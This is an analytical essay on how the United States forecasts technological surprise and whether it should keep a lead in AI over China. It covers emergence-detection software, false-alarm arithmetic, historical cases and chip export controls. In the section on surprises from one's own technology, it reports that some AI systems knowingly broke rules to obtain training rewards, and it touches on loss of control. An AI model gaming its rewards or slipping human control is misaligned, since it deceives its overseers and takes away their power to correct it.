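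The programme struggled to establish whether its software worked. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin's *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) found that most studies defined emergence loosely or not at all, and warned that an apparent new field might be an artefact of the model used to find it. FUSE tried comparing its rankings with experts' opinions and with the later use of technical terms. After consulting potential users, the programme decided that, to be useful, a system should be right in at least a third of its flags and catch at least half of the fields that took off.

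Murdick and two specialists in mapping science later tested a method against this standard. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, used citations to sort about 39 million papers into some 92,000 "research communities", each focused on a narrow problem. They tried to predict which communities would increase their share of the world's papers by more than 8 percent a year for three years. Their formula used four measures: how recently the community's share had peaked, how new its papers were, whether it had begun citing more recent work, and how many of its papers were in leading journals.

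The method met the standard in six of nine broad fields for forecasts made as of 2014. In computing, 172 of 3,261 communities went on to grow exceptionally. The method flagged about 258 communities, 111 of them correctly. Eight of its top ten choices in computing grew exceptionally, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. It did worst in the group of fields that includes law, economics and political science, where only a fifth of its flags were correct.

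These results should be discounted somewhat. The 2014 forecasts were not an independent test, because the researchers had set the formula's weights using outcomes for 2013 and 2014, though a formula with only four weights has little capacity to overfit. The forecasts also met the standard only after the researchers dropped communities with fewer than 20 papers a year. This is statistically reasonable, because a community can grow from five papers to seven by chance, but it leaves out new fields while they are still small, when a warning would be most useful.

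Klavans and colleagues also published ten forecasts from 2018, including generative adversarial networks (an early method for producing realistic images) and few-shot learning, and promised to score them once they had data up to 2021. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for those scores and did not find them. Gracia, whose company has a rival detector, also found no commercial provider or public foresight programme that publishes an evaluation of its own past lists.

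Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not be enough for technology warning. A field can grow because it is fashionable, and a secret programme may publish nothing. The software might show that Chinese work on a type of sensor is expanding quickly, but an analyst would still have to find out whether anyone was putting the sensor in a missile.

### Forecasting tournaments

IARPA also tried asking large numbers of people for forecasts. Its ForeST programme, which ran from June 2013 to June 2015, paid for SciCast, a prediction market that George Mason University managed. Participants in a prediction market bet on what will happen, and the current odds serve as the group's forecast. People who have been right before have more to bet with, so their opinions count for more.

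More than 10,000 scientists and engineers took part in the forecasting, which covered over 700 questions, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. Independent testers found that the forecasts beat existing benchmarks for accuracy by "up to 40%". That figure is a best case, and IARPA gave no average. Still, IARPA scored the forecasts against real events as they happened, which is true of few other warning methods.

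Participants could also link questions. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) gives the example of a question about whether Amazon would deliver packages by drone by the end of 2017, which a forecaster could link to another about upcoming aviation rulings. A change in the odds of one would change the odds of the other. This could help an intelligence agency decide what to watch, since following the strongest links would lead it to the events that matter most.

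Amazon made a trial delivery to a customer in England in December 2016 but did not start commercial drone deliveries in the United States until 2022, so the right answer depends on how strictly one reads the question. Good questions are hard to write, and somebody has to think of them first, so tournaments are better suited to judging how quickly a known technology will develop than to finding one that nobody has considered.

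AI models might eventually both read the papers and make the forecasts. *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* tested leading models on 4,760 scientific events that happened after their training data ended. The models could pick out plausible directions for research but could not reliably predict what would happen. More capable models have come out since, so this result may already be out of date.

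### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency tracks 1,000 technologies, and 10 of them will turn into real surprises. Its warning system catches 80 percent of the real surprises and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The system will catch 8 of the 10 surprises, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 990 technologies. Only about 14 percent of its 58 alarms will be real, even though the system classifies about 95 percent of the technologies correctly.

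This happens because surprises are so rare that even a small error rate among ordinary technologies produces more false alarms than there are surprises. Catching all 10 surprises would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17 percent, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5 percent to 2.5 percent would raise it to 24 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the system could wrongly flag only about 8 of the 990 ordinary technologies.

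The 5 percent in this example is realistic. In computing, the method that Klavans and colleagues tested wrongly flagged just under 5 percent of the communities that did not take off. Yet 43 percent of its flags were right, mainly because about 5 percent of computing communities grew exceptionally. If only 1 percent had grown that much, the same method would have been right about one time in eight. A rate this low is plausible. Gracia tracked topics in the medical literature and found that 1.4 percent tripled in volume within three years and reached 100 papers a year. Fast-growing technologies that also threaten a country's security must be rarer.

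Agencies can filter out many false alarms by checking alarms in stages. If specialists examined the 58 alarms, kept 90 percent of the real ones and threw out 90 percent of the false ones, about 7 real alarms and 5 false ones would remain. This is a good reason to have a Watch level before a Warning level. But the specialists' check only works if they have new evidence. If they rely on the same papers used by the software, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

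Analysts also have personal reasons to put up with false alarms. An analyst who misses a surprise may have to explain it to a congressional inquiry, while a false alarm usually wastes only a few people's time. If the analyst considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to warn whenever the chance of a surprise is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Most warnings issued near that threshold will be wrong, even when analysts are careful and honest.

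A false alarm about technology is also hard to expose. If the rival never builds the weapon, American preparations may have deterred it, or the weapon may just be late. The cost falls on other people, such as the taxpayers who fund a defence against the weapon. Iraq was an exception. In 2002 the agencies judged that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme, and the agencies' reputation suffered for years. But that false alarm helped to start a war, and few warnings about sensors or software get as much scrutiny.

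Too many warnings may eventually cause the misses that analysts are trying to avoid, because officials who find that only one warning in seven is correct will start ignoring them. Forecasting tournaments partly remedy this, because forecasters have to give a probability and get a worse score for exaggerating it.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. The intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 of them in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

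By September 1961 the United States had photographs from its first spy satellites, and the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high, since the Soviet Union had four launch pads in service at its missile base at Plesetsk. The United States had dozens of missiles ready at the time.

The missile was the R-7, a version of which had launched Sputnik. The agencies had been right about the satellite because they only needed to know roughly when the rocket would be able to fly. To predict the number of missiles, they also had to know how many the Soviet leaders would choose to build. The R-7 was enormous and slow to fuel, so the leaders decided to build very few and wait for a better design. The agencies had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and many people treated that figure as a forecast.

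Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Domestic interests in the US probably contributed too. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, estimated a larger Soviet force than the Army and Navy did.

The 2005 method would not have prevented this error. The R-7 would have qualified for an Alert as soon as one was in service, and four missiles would have received the same rating as 500.

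### Huawei and 5G

American officials made the opposite mistake with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in May 2022, the chairman, Mark Warner, said policymakers got a "wakeup call" when they realised that Huawei had become the dominant global supplier of communications infrastructure and was poised to dominate 5G mobile networks. He blamed complacency about American innovation and "a little bit of inattention" to China's aims, according to a report of the hearing on the CSET website.

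In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee published an investigation into Huawei and its competitor ZTE, and urged American network operators not to buy from either because of the risk of spying. But officials missed the commercial side. Huawei was winning contracts around the world, and no large American company still made the main radio equipment for mobile networks. When the United States later asked its allies to avoid Huawei, the main alternatives came from three other foreign companies, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

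An analyst could have seen this coming from public information. Huawei announced its contracts, and market researchers published its share of sales. James Mulvenon, a specialist on China, told the same hearing that the Chinese government's strategies and the data behind them were public, but in Chinese, which he called the country's "first layer" of cryptography. But the sales figures were available in English, so language doesn't fully explain why the agencies were surprised. They were looking for security threats, and a company selling good equipment at low prices did not look like one until it had won the market.

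### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had fully released only the month before. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

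Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many American AI developers said DeepSeek had surprised them, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Yet Chinese media had published admiring profiles of the company since 2023, describing its ambition to build artificial general intelligence, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. In May 2024 DeepSeek started a price war among Chinese AI companies. By that autumn some Pentagon employees were reportedly using its chatbot, and in November it released a preview of R1. The V3 paper, which gave the training cost that later alarmed investors, had been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell.

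The intelligence agencies may have known all this, since most of their work is secret. If so, the warning either did not reach the officials who were surprised or did not convince them.

The Cipher Brief argues that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following Chinese policy, because Hangzhou, where it is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. That connection is easier to make in hindsight. Many companies in Hangzhou could benefit from the same subsidies, and the Chinese startups that drew the most attention in 2024 were the group the press called the "AI tigers", which did not include DeepSeek. An analyst who raised an alarm about every ambitious, well-funded Chinese AI company would have caught DeepSeek, but would also have flagged many companies that most people have since forgotten.

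Later analysis supported only part of the surprise. The most striking claim was that V3 had cost only $5.6 million to train. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and noted in its paper that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's best model trailed the leading American ones, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity, and that one American model cost about a third less for comparable work. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls on China, so it had a stake in the findings.

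DeepSeek had made real advances in efficiency and was closer to the leading American companies than most officials had thought in 2024. In January 2025, many people overcorrected by confusing the price of one training run with the cost of building an AI company. To prevent both mistakes, a warning would have had to draw attention to DeepSeek early and explain what its figures meant.

### Proposals to use more public information

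The Huawei and DeepSeek cases both suggest that the United States could learn much more from public information. Murdick, who had managed FUSE and was director of CSET by 2022, testified at the Senate hearing that year that China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analysing open sources on science and technology, and that they helped China choose what to work on and avoid being surprised by foreign inventions. Murdick knew of no part of the US government that had "developed a scalable countermeasure".

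The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The Chinese figure measures staff rather than useful findings, and Murdick gave no equivalent American figure. American companies and universities also employ many people who follow foreign research as part of their jobs, though they don't report to the government. However, China has an advantage in language, because most Chinese scientists can read English and few American scientists can read Chinese. China would therefore learn more even if both countries employed the same number of readers.

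Murdick wanted a permanent organisation of several hundred analysts, about half of them around Washington and the rest near centres of innovation elsewhere. It would use only unclassified sources and sit outside the intelligence community, whose legal authority and incentives he considered unsuitable. One reason is that the agencies concentrate on foreign threats, but measuring a lead requires studying American technology too. CSET had already built a prototype, so Murdick was recommending an expansion of work his own centre did. More analysts would raise more false alarms, unless some of them spent their time checking the others' findings.

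The Cipher Brief proposes a regular public report on the technologies that will matter most to American security and competitiveness, with China as the main concern. The National Intelligence Council would prepare it with help from companies in the United States and allied countries, and the agencies would brief Congress and the public on it every year. The Pentagon's annual public report on the Chinese military, which Congress has required since 2000, is a precedent. Existing law requires a report on technological leadership only once every four years and does not require its publication.

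A public report would reveal to China some of what American analysts had noticed, and the agencies would have to leave out anything from a secret source. But the report could reach engineers, investors and officials without security clearances, some of whom would know when the agencies were wrong. If each edition gave probabilities and dates, readers could count the misses and false alarms a few years later.

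## From fear of surprise to the case for a lead

Better warning would not catch every surprise, so many American officials want a second form of protection, which is to stay so far ahead that no rival's advance can do much harm. Congress relied on something like this idea when it required the intelligence agencies to support US "leadership" in technology, but the statute does not explain how leadership makes a country safer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

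1. A rival may reach a decisive capability before the United States notices.
2. The damage would be large and hard to reverse.
3. The rival is trying to reach the same capability as the United States.
4. A country that is ahead suffers fewer surprises and recovers from them faster.
5. So the United States should stay ahead.

Most supporters rely on one or two of these steps and take the others for granted. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that staying ahead costs less and creates fewer dangers than other ways of preparing. Someone could accept all four premises and still want the government to spend the money on stronger defences.

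### Three versions of the argument

*A Contested Future*, written around 2022 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is the version most concerned with surprise. SCSP is a think tank that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded in 2021. The paper describes "a story of strategic surprise" in microchips, 5G and AI. American companies had moved chip production abroad because it was cheaper, until a few companies in East Asia made all of the most advanced chips. Chinese-backed companies were on course to control network equipment in much of the world. China was investing in a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, four years before an American commission produced a comparable plan.

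SCSP also described what would happen if the United States lost. China would capture most of the profits and jobs from new technology, and US allies that depended on Chinese networks would stop opposing Beijing in a crisis. China would annex Taiwan, which produced 92 percent of leading-edge chips, and could then cut off the US chip supply. SCSP expected the outcome to be clear by the end of the decade.

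Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, puts more weight on how much the leader stands to gain. In his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) called AI "the pivotal technology" because whoever leads in it will be able to lead in nearly all other technologies. He thinks America's "ace card" is its access to the best chips, which American companies design and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce. He quoted an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

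Pottinger was arguing against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Some supporters of the sales hoped China would become dependent on American chips and give up making its own. In reply, Pottinger quoted the vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who had said the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better" and perhaps eventually take the lead.

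The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, went furthest. In its 2024 annual report, it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' orders priority over other customers'.

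These supporters want different kinds of lead. The commission wanted to reach one capability first, Pottinger wants to keep an advantage in computing power, and SCSP is at least as worried about factories and market share. A country could have the first two leads and still lose in the way SCSP describes.

### Could a decisive advance arrive unseen?

SCSP's other two cases were as public as Huawei's rise in 5G. China published its AI plan, and the location of the chip factories was common knowledge in the industry. These cases are a good reason to read more widely but a weaker reason to stay ahead, because the US share of chip manufacturing was shrinking even while American companies led the world in chip design.

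DeepSeek's models were public before they caused alarm, and so was the next Chinese model to cause surprise, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

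The comfort was partly justified. Before the end of the month, British and American government testers reported that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire took this to mean that K3 was closer to six months behind at hacking.

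Moonshot also published K3's weights, so anyone could download and study the model. A country planning a secret leap would not normally give away its best work, although a military laboratory could be doing something no company knows about. American companies are often more secretive. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, pointed out that Anthropic had not let outsiders try Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. For now, Beijing may have more reason than Washington to fear an advance it cannot see.

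The strong form of premise 1 depends on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own successors so quickly that a small lead becomes an overwhelming one. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously and note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so governments will disagree about who is ahead. Some preparations would be visible, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, but a better training method could go unnoticed.

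Even then, the capability might not be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far more capable than people. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so views on whether one would give a decisive advantage rest on theory. Ordinary surprises, such as a strong model or a cheap product, have been common and rarely decisive.

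### How bad would it be, and for how long?

SCSP's losing scenario combines many separate misfortunes, and SCSP accepts that only some of them might happen. Its account of 5G also suggests that a country can recover, because diplomatic pressure and export controls eventually slowed Huawei's advance. SCSP says determined efforts by two administrations and Congress averted the crises in all three technologies. Congress had to spend billions of dollars on chip factories as part of the recovery, but the losses were not permanent.

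A Chinese conquest of Taiwan would be much harder to reverse, and so would a lead that kept growing. Pottinger's claim that AI leads to all other technologies is important because, if true, it would make such a lead more likely. If China used better AI to design better chips, and used those chips to train better AI, the United States might never catch up.

Rendall and colleagues report the usual reply, which is that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and that people have to learn to use them. A country that designed a superior drone in an afternoon would still need a factory, suppliers and trained crews. These delays would give a rival time to respond, though less if AI also sped up the factories.

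Supporters of a lead can answer that it is worth spending a lot of money to prevent a small chance of a permanent loss. That is correct, but the same reasoning applies to any other permanent loss. Rendall and colleagues use it to argue for caution about advanced AI itself, because people might lose control of it. High stakes are a reason to seek a lead only if the lead makes the worst outcomes less likely overall.

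### Is China running the same race?

Premise 3 is the most disputed. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They want AI to raise output in manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and they are focusing on cheap models, wide adoption, and AI in physical machines such as robots and cars. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

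Two weeks later, Lohn, who leads a research team at CSET, gave a similar account to the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project. He said American companies want the most capable AI whatever it costs, while the Chinese are racing to "maximize reach" with free models that are good enough for most jobs. He warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the most advanced models.

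China's handling of the H200 supports Lohn's argument. The US government cleared the chip for sale to China, with conditions, in January 2026, but the Commerce Secretary told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any. A government racing towards AGI would probably have bought them. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, so at least some of them want more computing power, even if their government is less keen for them to get it from foreign chips.

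Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem to be racing, at least in public. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The US Air Force was one such group during the missile gap.

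A self-interested person can still be right, and there is evidence of Chinese ambition besides the plan to lead in AI by 2030. Xi Jinping has called technology "the main battleground" of strategic competition, and in October 2025 he demanded "extraordinary measures" to achieve semiconductor breakthroughs. According to Pottinger, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for the chip industry that December, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. Chan, who doubts that the government wants AGI, calls the chip effort "Manhattan Project-like" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving AGI.

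This evidence shows that Beijing wants to be a leader in AI and to stop depending on foreign chips. A government racing to AGI would want both, but so would one that only wanted better factories and protection from American sanctions. The public evidence therefore fits Chan's account better than the commission's. But intentions can change quickly, and Chinese companies that trail by months could reach AGI soon after American companies even if AGI was never national policy.

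If Chan and Lohn are right, the United States may be protecting the wrong lead, because having the best model does little to prevent surprise from a rival that is better at using an older one, for instance in large numbers of cheap drones. Premise 3 could also become true because Americans believe it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the United States insists that a race is under way.

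### Does being ahead prevent surprise?

The case for premise 4 is fairly intuitive. Researchers who have already built something know what it can do, recognise the signs that somebody else is building it, and can work on a defence before they need one. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before others had a similar tool. A six-month lead would give them about six months to make repairs.

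Lohn pointed out, however, that software companies cannot fix a flaw without distributing a patch, which attackers can study to learn what the flaw was. Many hospitals, power stations and offices install patches late, and AI shortens the time an attacker needs. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore "inadvertently hand a deluge of intrusion tools" to the country's adversaries.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, but this lead did not prevent surprise either. In 1948 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested their first in August 1949. Spies in the American programme had passed on the design, so American work helped to produce the surprise. The lead was more useful for recovering from it. The United States still had far more bombs, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in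 1952, before the Soviet Union had one.

American AI companies have a similar problem with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accused Chinese companies of doing this. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese researchers also publish real innovations. But it soon gives Chinese companies part of each American advance, so American companies have to keep improving their models to maintain the same lead.

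Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered a different defence of premise 4 in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead lets a country slow down at the critical moment and use part of its lead to work on safety. A country with a rival two weeks behind would not have time to do this. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lead helps only if the country that holds it is willing to use it this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would do what people want. A government that treats every month of its lead as essential would find it especially hard to give one up.

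### Surprises from one's own technology

A country can be surprised by its own technology as well as by a rival. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, argued in "Technology Roulette", a 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security, that superiority is not the same as security. New military technologies are complex, hard to understand and likely to interact with one another in ways nobody planned. He expected accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, and thought the American military would sometimes lose control of what it had created.

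Danzig's main point is that a lead works partly by deterring rivals from attacking, and deterrence does not prevent accidents such as a faulty program or an escaped pathogen. Other countries also tend to copy new weapons soon after they appear, often with less money and care for safety. A country that hurries to invent a weapon may therefore end up in a world where less careful countries have it too.

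AI systems already surprise their developers in unpleasant ways. Rendall and colleagues say that some systems have knowingly broken rules to get the rewards used in their training, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The most advanced developer is usually the first to see a new kind of failure, because nobody else has a system capable of it.

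Defenders of a lead reply that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it is better if a careful country builds them first. This is reasonable if the leader is more careful and the effort to stay ahead does not make it careless. Suppose a lead would cut the chance of a disastrous foreign surprise over ten years from 4 percent to 2 percent. If the hurry raised the chance of an equally bad accident at home from 1 percent to 4 percent, the country would be in more danger overall. Nobody knows the real figures, but the case for a lead is incomplete if it leaves out the added risk of an accident at home.

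Even some supporters of American leadership share this worry. In 2025, Schmidt, SCSP's founder, wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's attempt to make itself safer makes another feel less safe. The second country responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. A lead is especially likely to cause this because one country can be ahead only if the other is behind.

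Chan's account of the Chinese chip industry is the best evidence that this is already happening. China had wanted its own chips for decades, but he thinks American restrictions under Trump and Biden "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese-made chips had 41 percent. Chan expects export controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

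Pottinger says that China's rulers are welcome to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on second place, and compares the situation to the 1980s, when American research on missile defence alarmed the Soviet Union. This makes sense if China stays in second place, but if the spending eventually succeeds, the United States will have lost both its lead in chips and its ability to withhold them.

Rendall and colleagues also consider whether fear of falling behind could cause a war, since states have sometimes attacked a rival before it could gain a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack, because both have nuclear weapons and few leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. The risk would rise if one country could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. Taiwan adds to the risk because both countries already regard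 it as vital and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

A lead may still be worth keeping, since a country that fell behind to reassure its rival might only make that rival more confident. But the dilemma makes some ways of keeping a lead more dangerous than others. Funding research and attracting foreign scientists threaten China less than cutting off its supplies, and a lead in defensive technology is less alarming than a lead in weapons.

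### Other ways to prepare

Resilience means limiting the damage from a surprise, whoever causes it. Most of the major cyber intrusions that Lohn reviewed exploited basic lapses, such as default passwords and unencrypted data. Fixing these would help against Chinese hackers, criminals and future AI systems, without anyone having to predict which would attack. A second source of chips would likewise help no matter what disrupted the first. Resilience is less useful against a capability that no defence can withstand, which is why supporters of a lead emphasise decisive advances.

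Hedging means keeping several options open by making small investments in technologies that may never matter. The United States had a hedge in 1957, mostly by accident, and it gave the country the means to catch up after Sputnik. The Army put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, using a relative of the Redstone rocket that Eisenhower's administration had passed over in 1955.

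A fast follower lets somebody else pay for a discovery and then copies it. Chinese AI companies have shown that this can work. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Following is a poor strategy if the leader can keep its methods secret or if being first decides the contest. It would also be harder for the United States than it has been for China, because a follower needs somebody else at the frontier to copy.

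A sensible government would use all of these, and the United States already does to some extent. It still has to decide how much extra to spend on a lead. For most technologies, resilience and hedging are probably better value, because advances are visible and rivals can copy them. The case for spending heavily on a lead is strongest for AI, because AI progress might speed up further progress, but Danzig's warning about accidents also applies most strongly to AI.

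### How large the lead is in late 2026

American AI models are still ahead of Chinese ones, though the size of the lead depends on the measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), has kept testing Chinese models since its 2025 report on DeepSeek. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025 and matched an Anthropic model from February 2026 in hacking ability.

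Other figures come from analysts and the press. Bloomberg Intelligence puts the performance gap at 6%, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a smaller percentage, but China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result. The software organisation Mozilla puts the lag for China's open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) gives the newest figure in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, as a warning that the gap may widen.

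| Measure | Date | How far behind Chinese models are |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI tests of GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | About 6 months at release |
| CAISI tests of GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months at release |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, performance | June 2026 | 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year |
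| Mozilla, open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 months |
| China Daily, performance | October 2026 | Around 3 percent |
| Ahmed, possible future gap | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Four to eight months is a fair summary of the lead as measured in time. The lead looks smaller in percentages partly because many tests have become too easy. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of difficult science questions, against 92.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But on a private CAISI test of converting software from one programming language to another, it scored 41.7 percent against 80.1 percent. Averaging in many easy tests makes the two models look closer than they are on hard tasks.

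The United States has a larger lead in computing power, if McGuire's comparison of chips is right, but no clear lead in how widely its models are used. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. American companies, however, earn much more from their models.

Today's gap is the wrong measure for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the progress China makes with its own chips, talent and data from the progress it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and espionage. If the second part is large, an American slowdown would also slow China, and a six-month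 lead would last longer than six months.

### Protecting the lead with chip controls

The chip controls are an attempt to slow the second part. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips working together, often for months. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones.

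The government loosened these controls in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials would consider each licence application for chips like the H200 on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not face delays, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. China could receive at most half as many of each product as American customers had. The department said the change would protect the country's "technological superiority", the same purpose Pottinger had invoked the day before in opposing the sales.

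Remote access was a gap in the controls. A Chinese company needed a licence to put restricted chips in its own data centre, even outside China, but it could rent time on someone else's chips. An engineer in Beijing could train a model on machines in Malaysia without any chip entering China.

Commerce tried to close this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The notice calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the official term. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers these companies' subsidiaries. Officials will review applications case by case.

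The rule applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that later starts serving such customers must get a licence. If it was already serving them, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Commerce exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use because it does not consider them the same kind of threat.

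Two other parts of the rule deal with evasion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Commerce also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

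Commerce justifies the rule by saying that a rival could use this computing power to develop weapons, spy, disrupt networks and steal algorithms. According to the notice, the rule will "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. That would happen only if data-centre owners identified their customers, including the owners behind any shell companies, and refused those without a licence. Chinese companies could also respond by buying more chips from Huawei, which would help the industry that the earlier controls were meant to hold back.

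That same month, however, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security delayed until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The government had first suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, so it has been willing to trade some protection of its lead for other things it wants from Beijing.

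## What a ten-to-one advantage in engineers is worth

A country needs chips and skilled people to keep a technological lead, and many Americans believe that China has far more skilled people. In a Fortune opinion article, *China graduates 1.3 million engineers per year*, Eremenko and Srivastava (2026) put the American figure at about 130,000, a ratio of ten to one. They gave no source. They proposed AI agents that do engineering work as the remedy. Eremenko runs a company that is developing such an agent, and Srivastava's employer is testing it.

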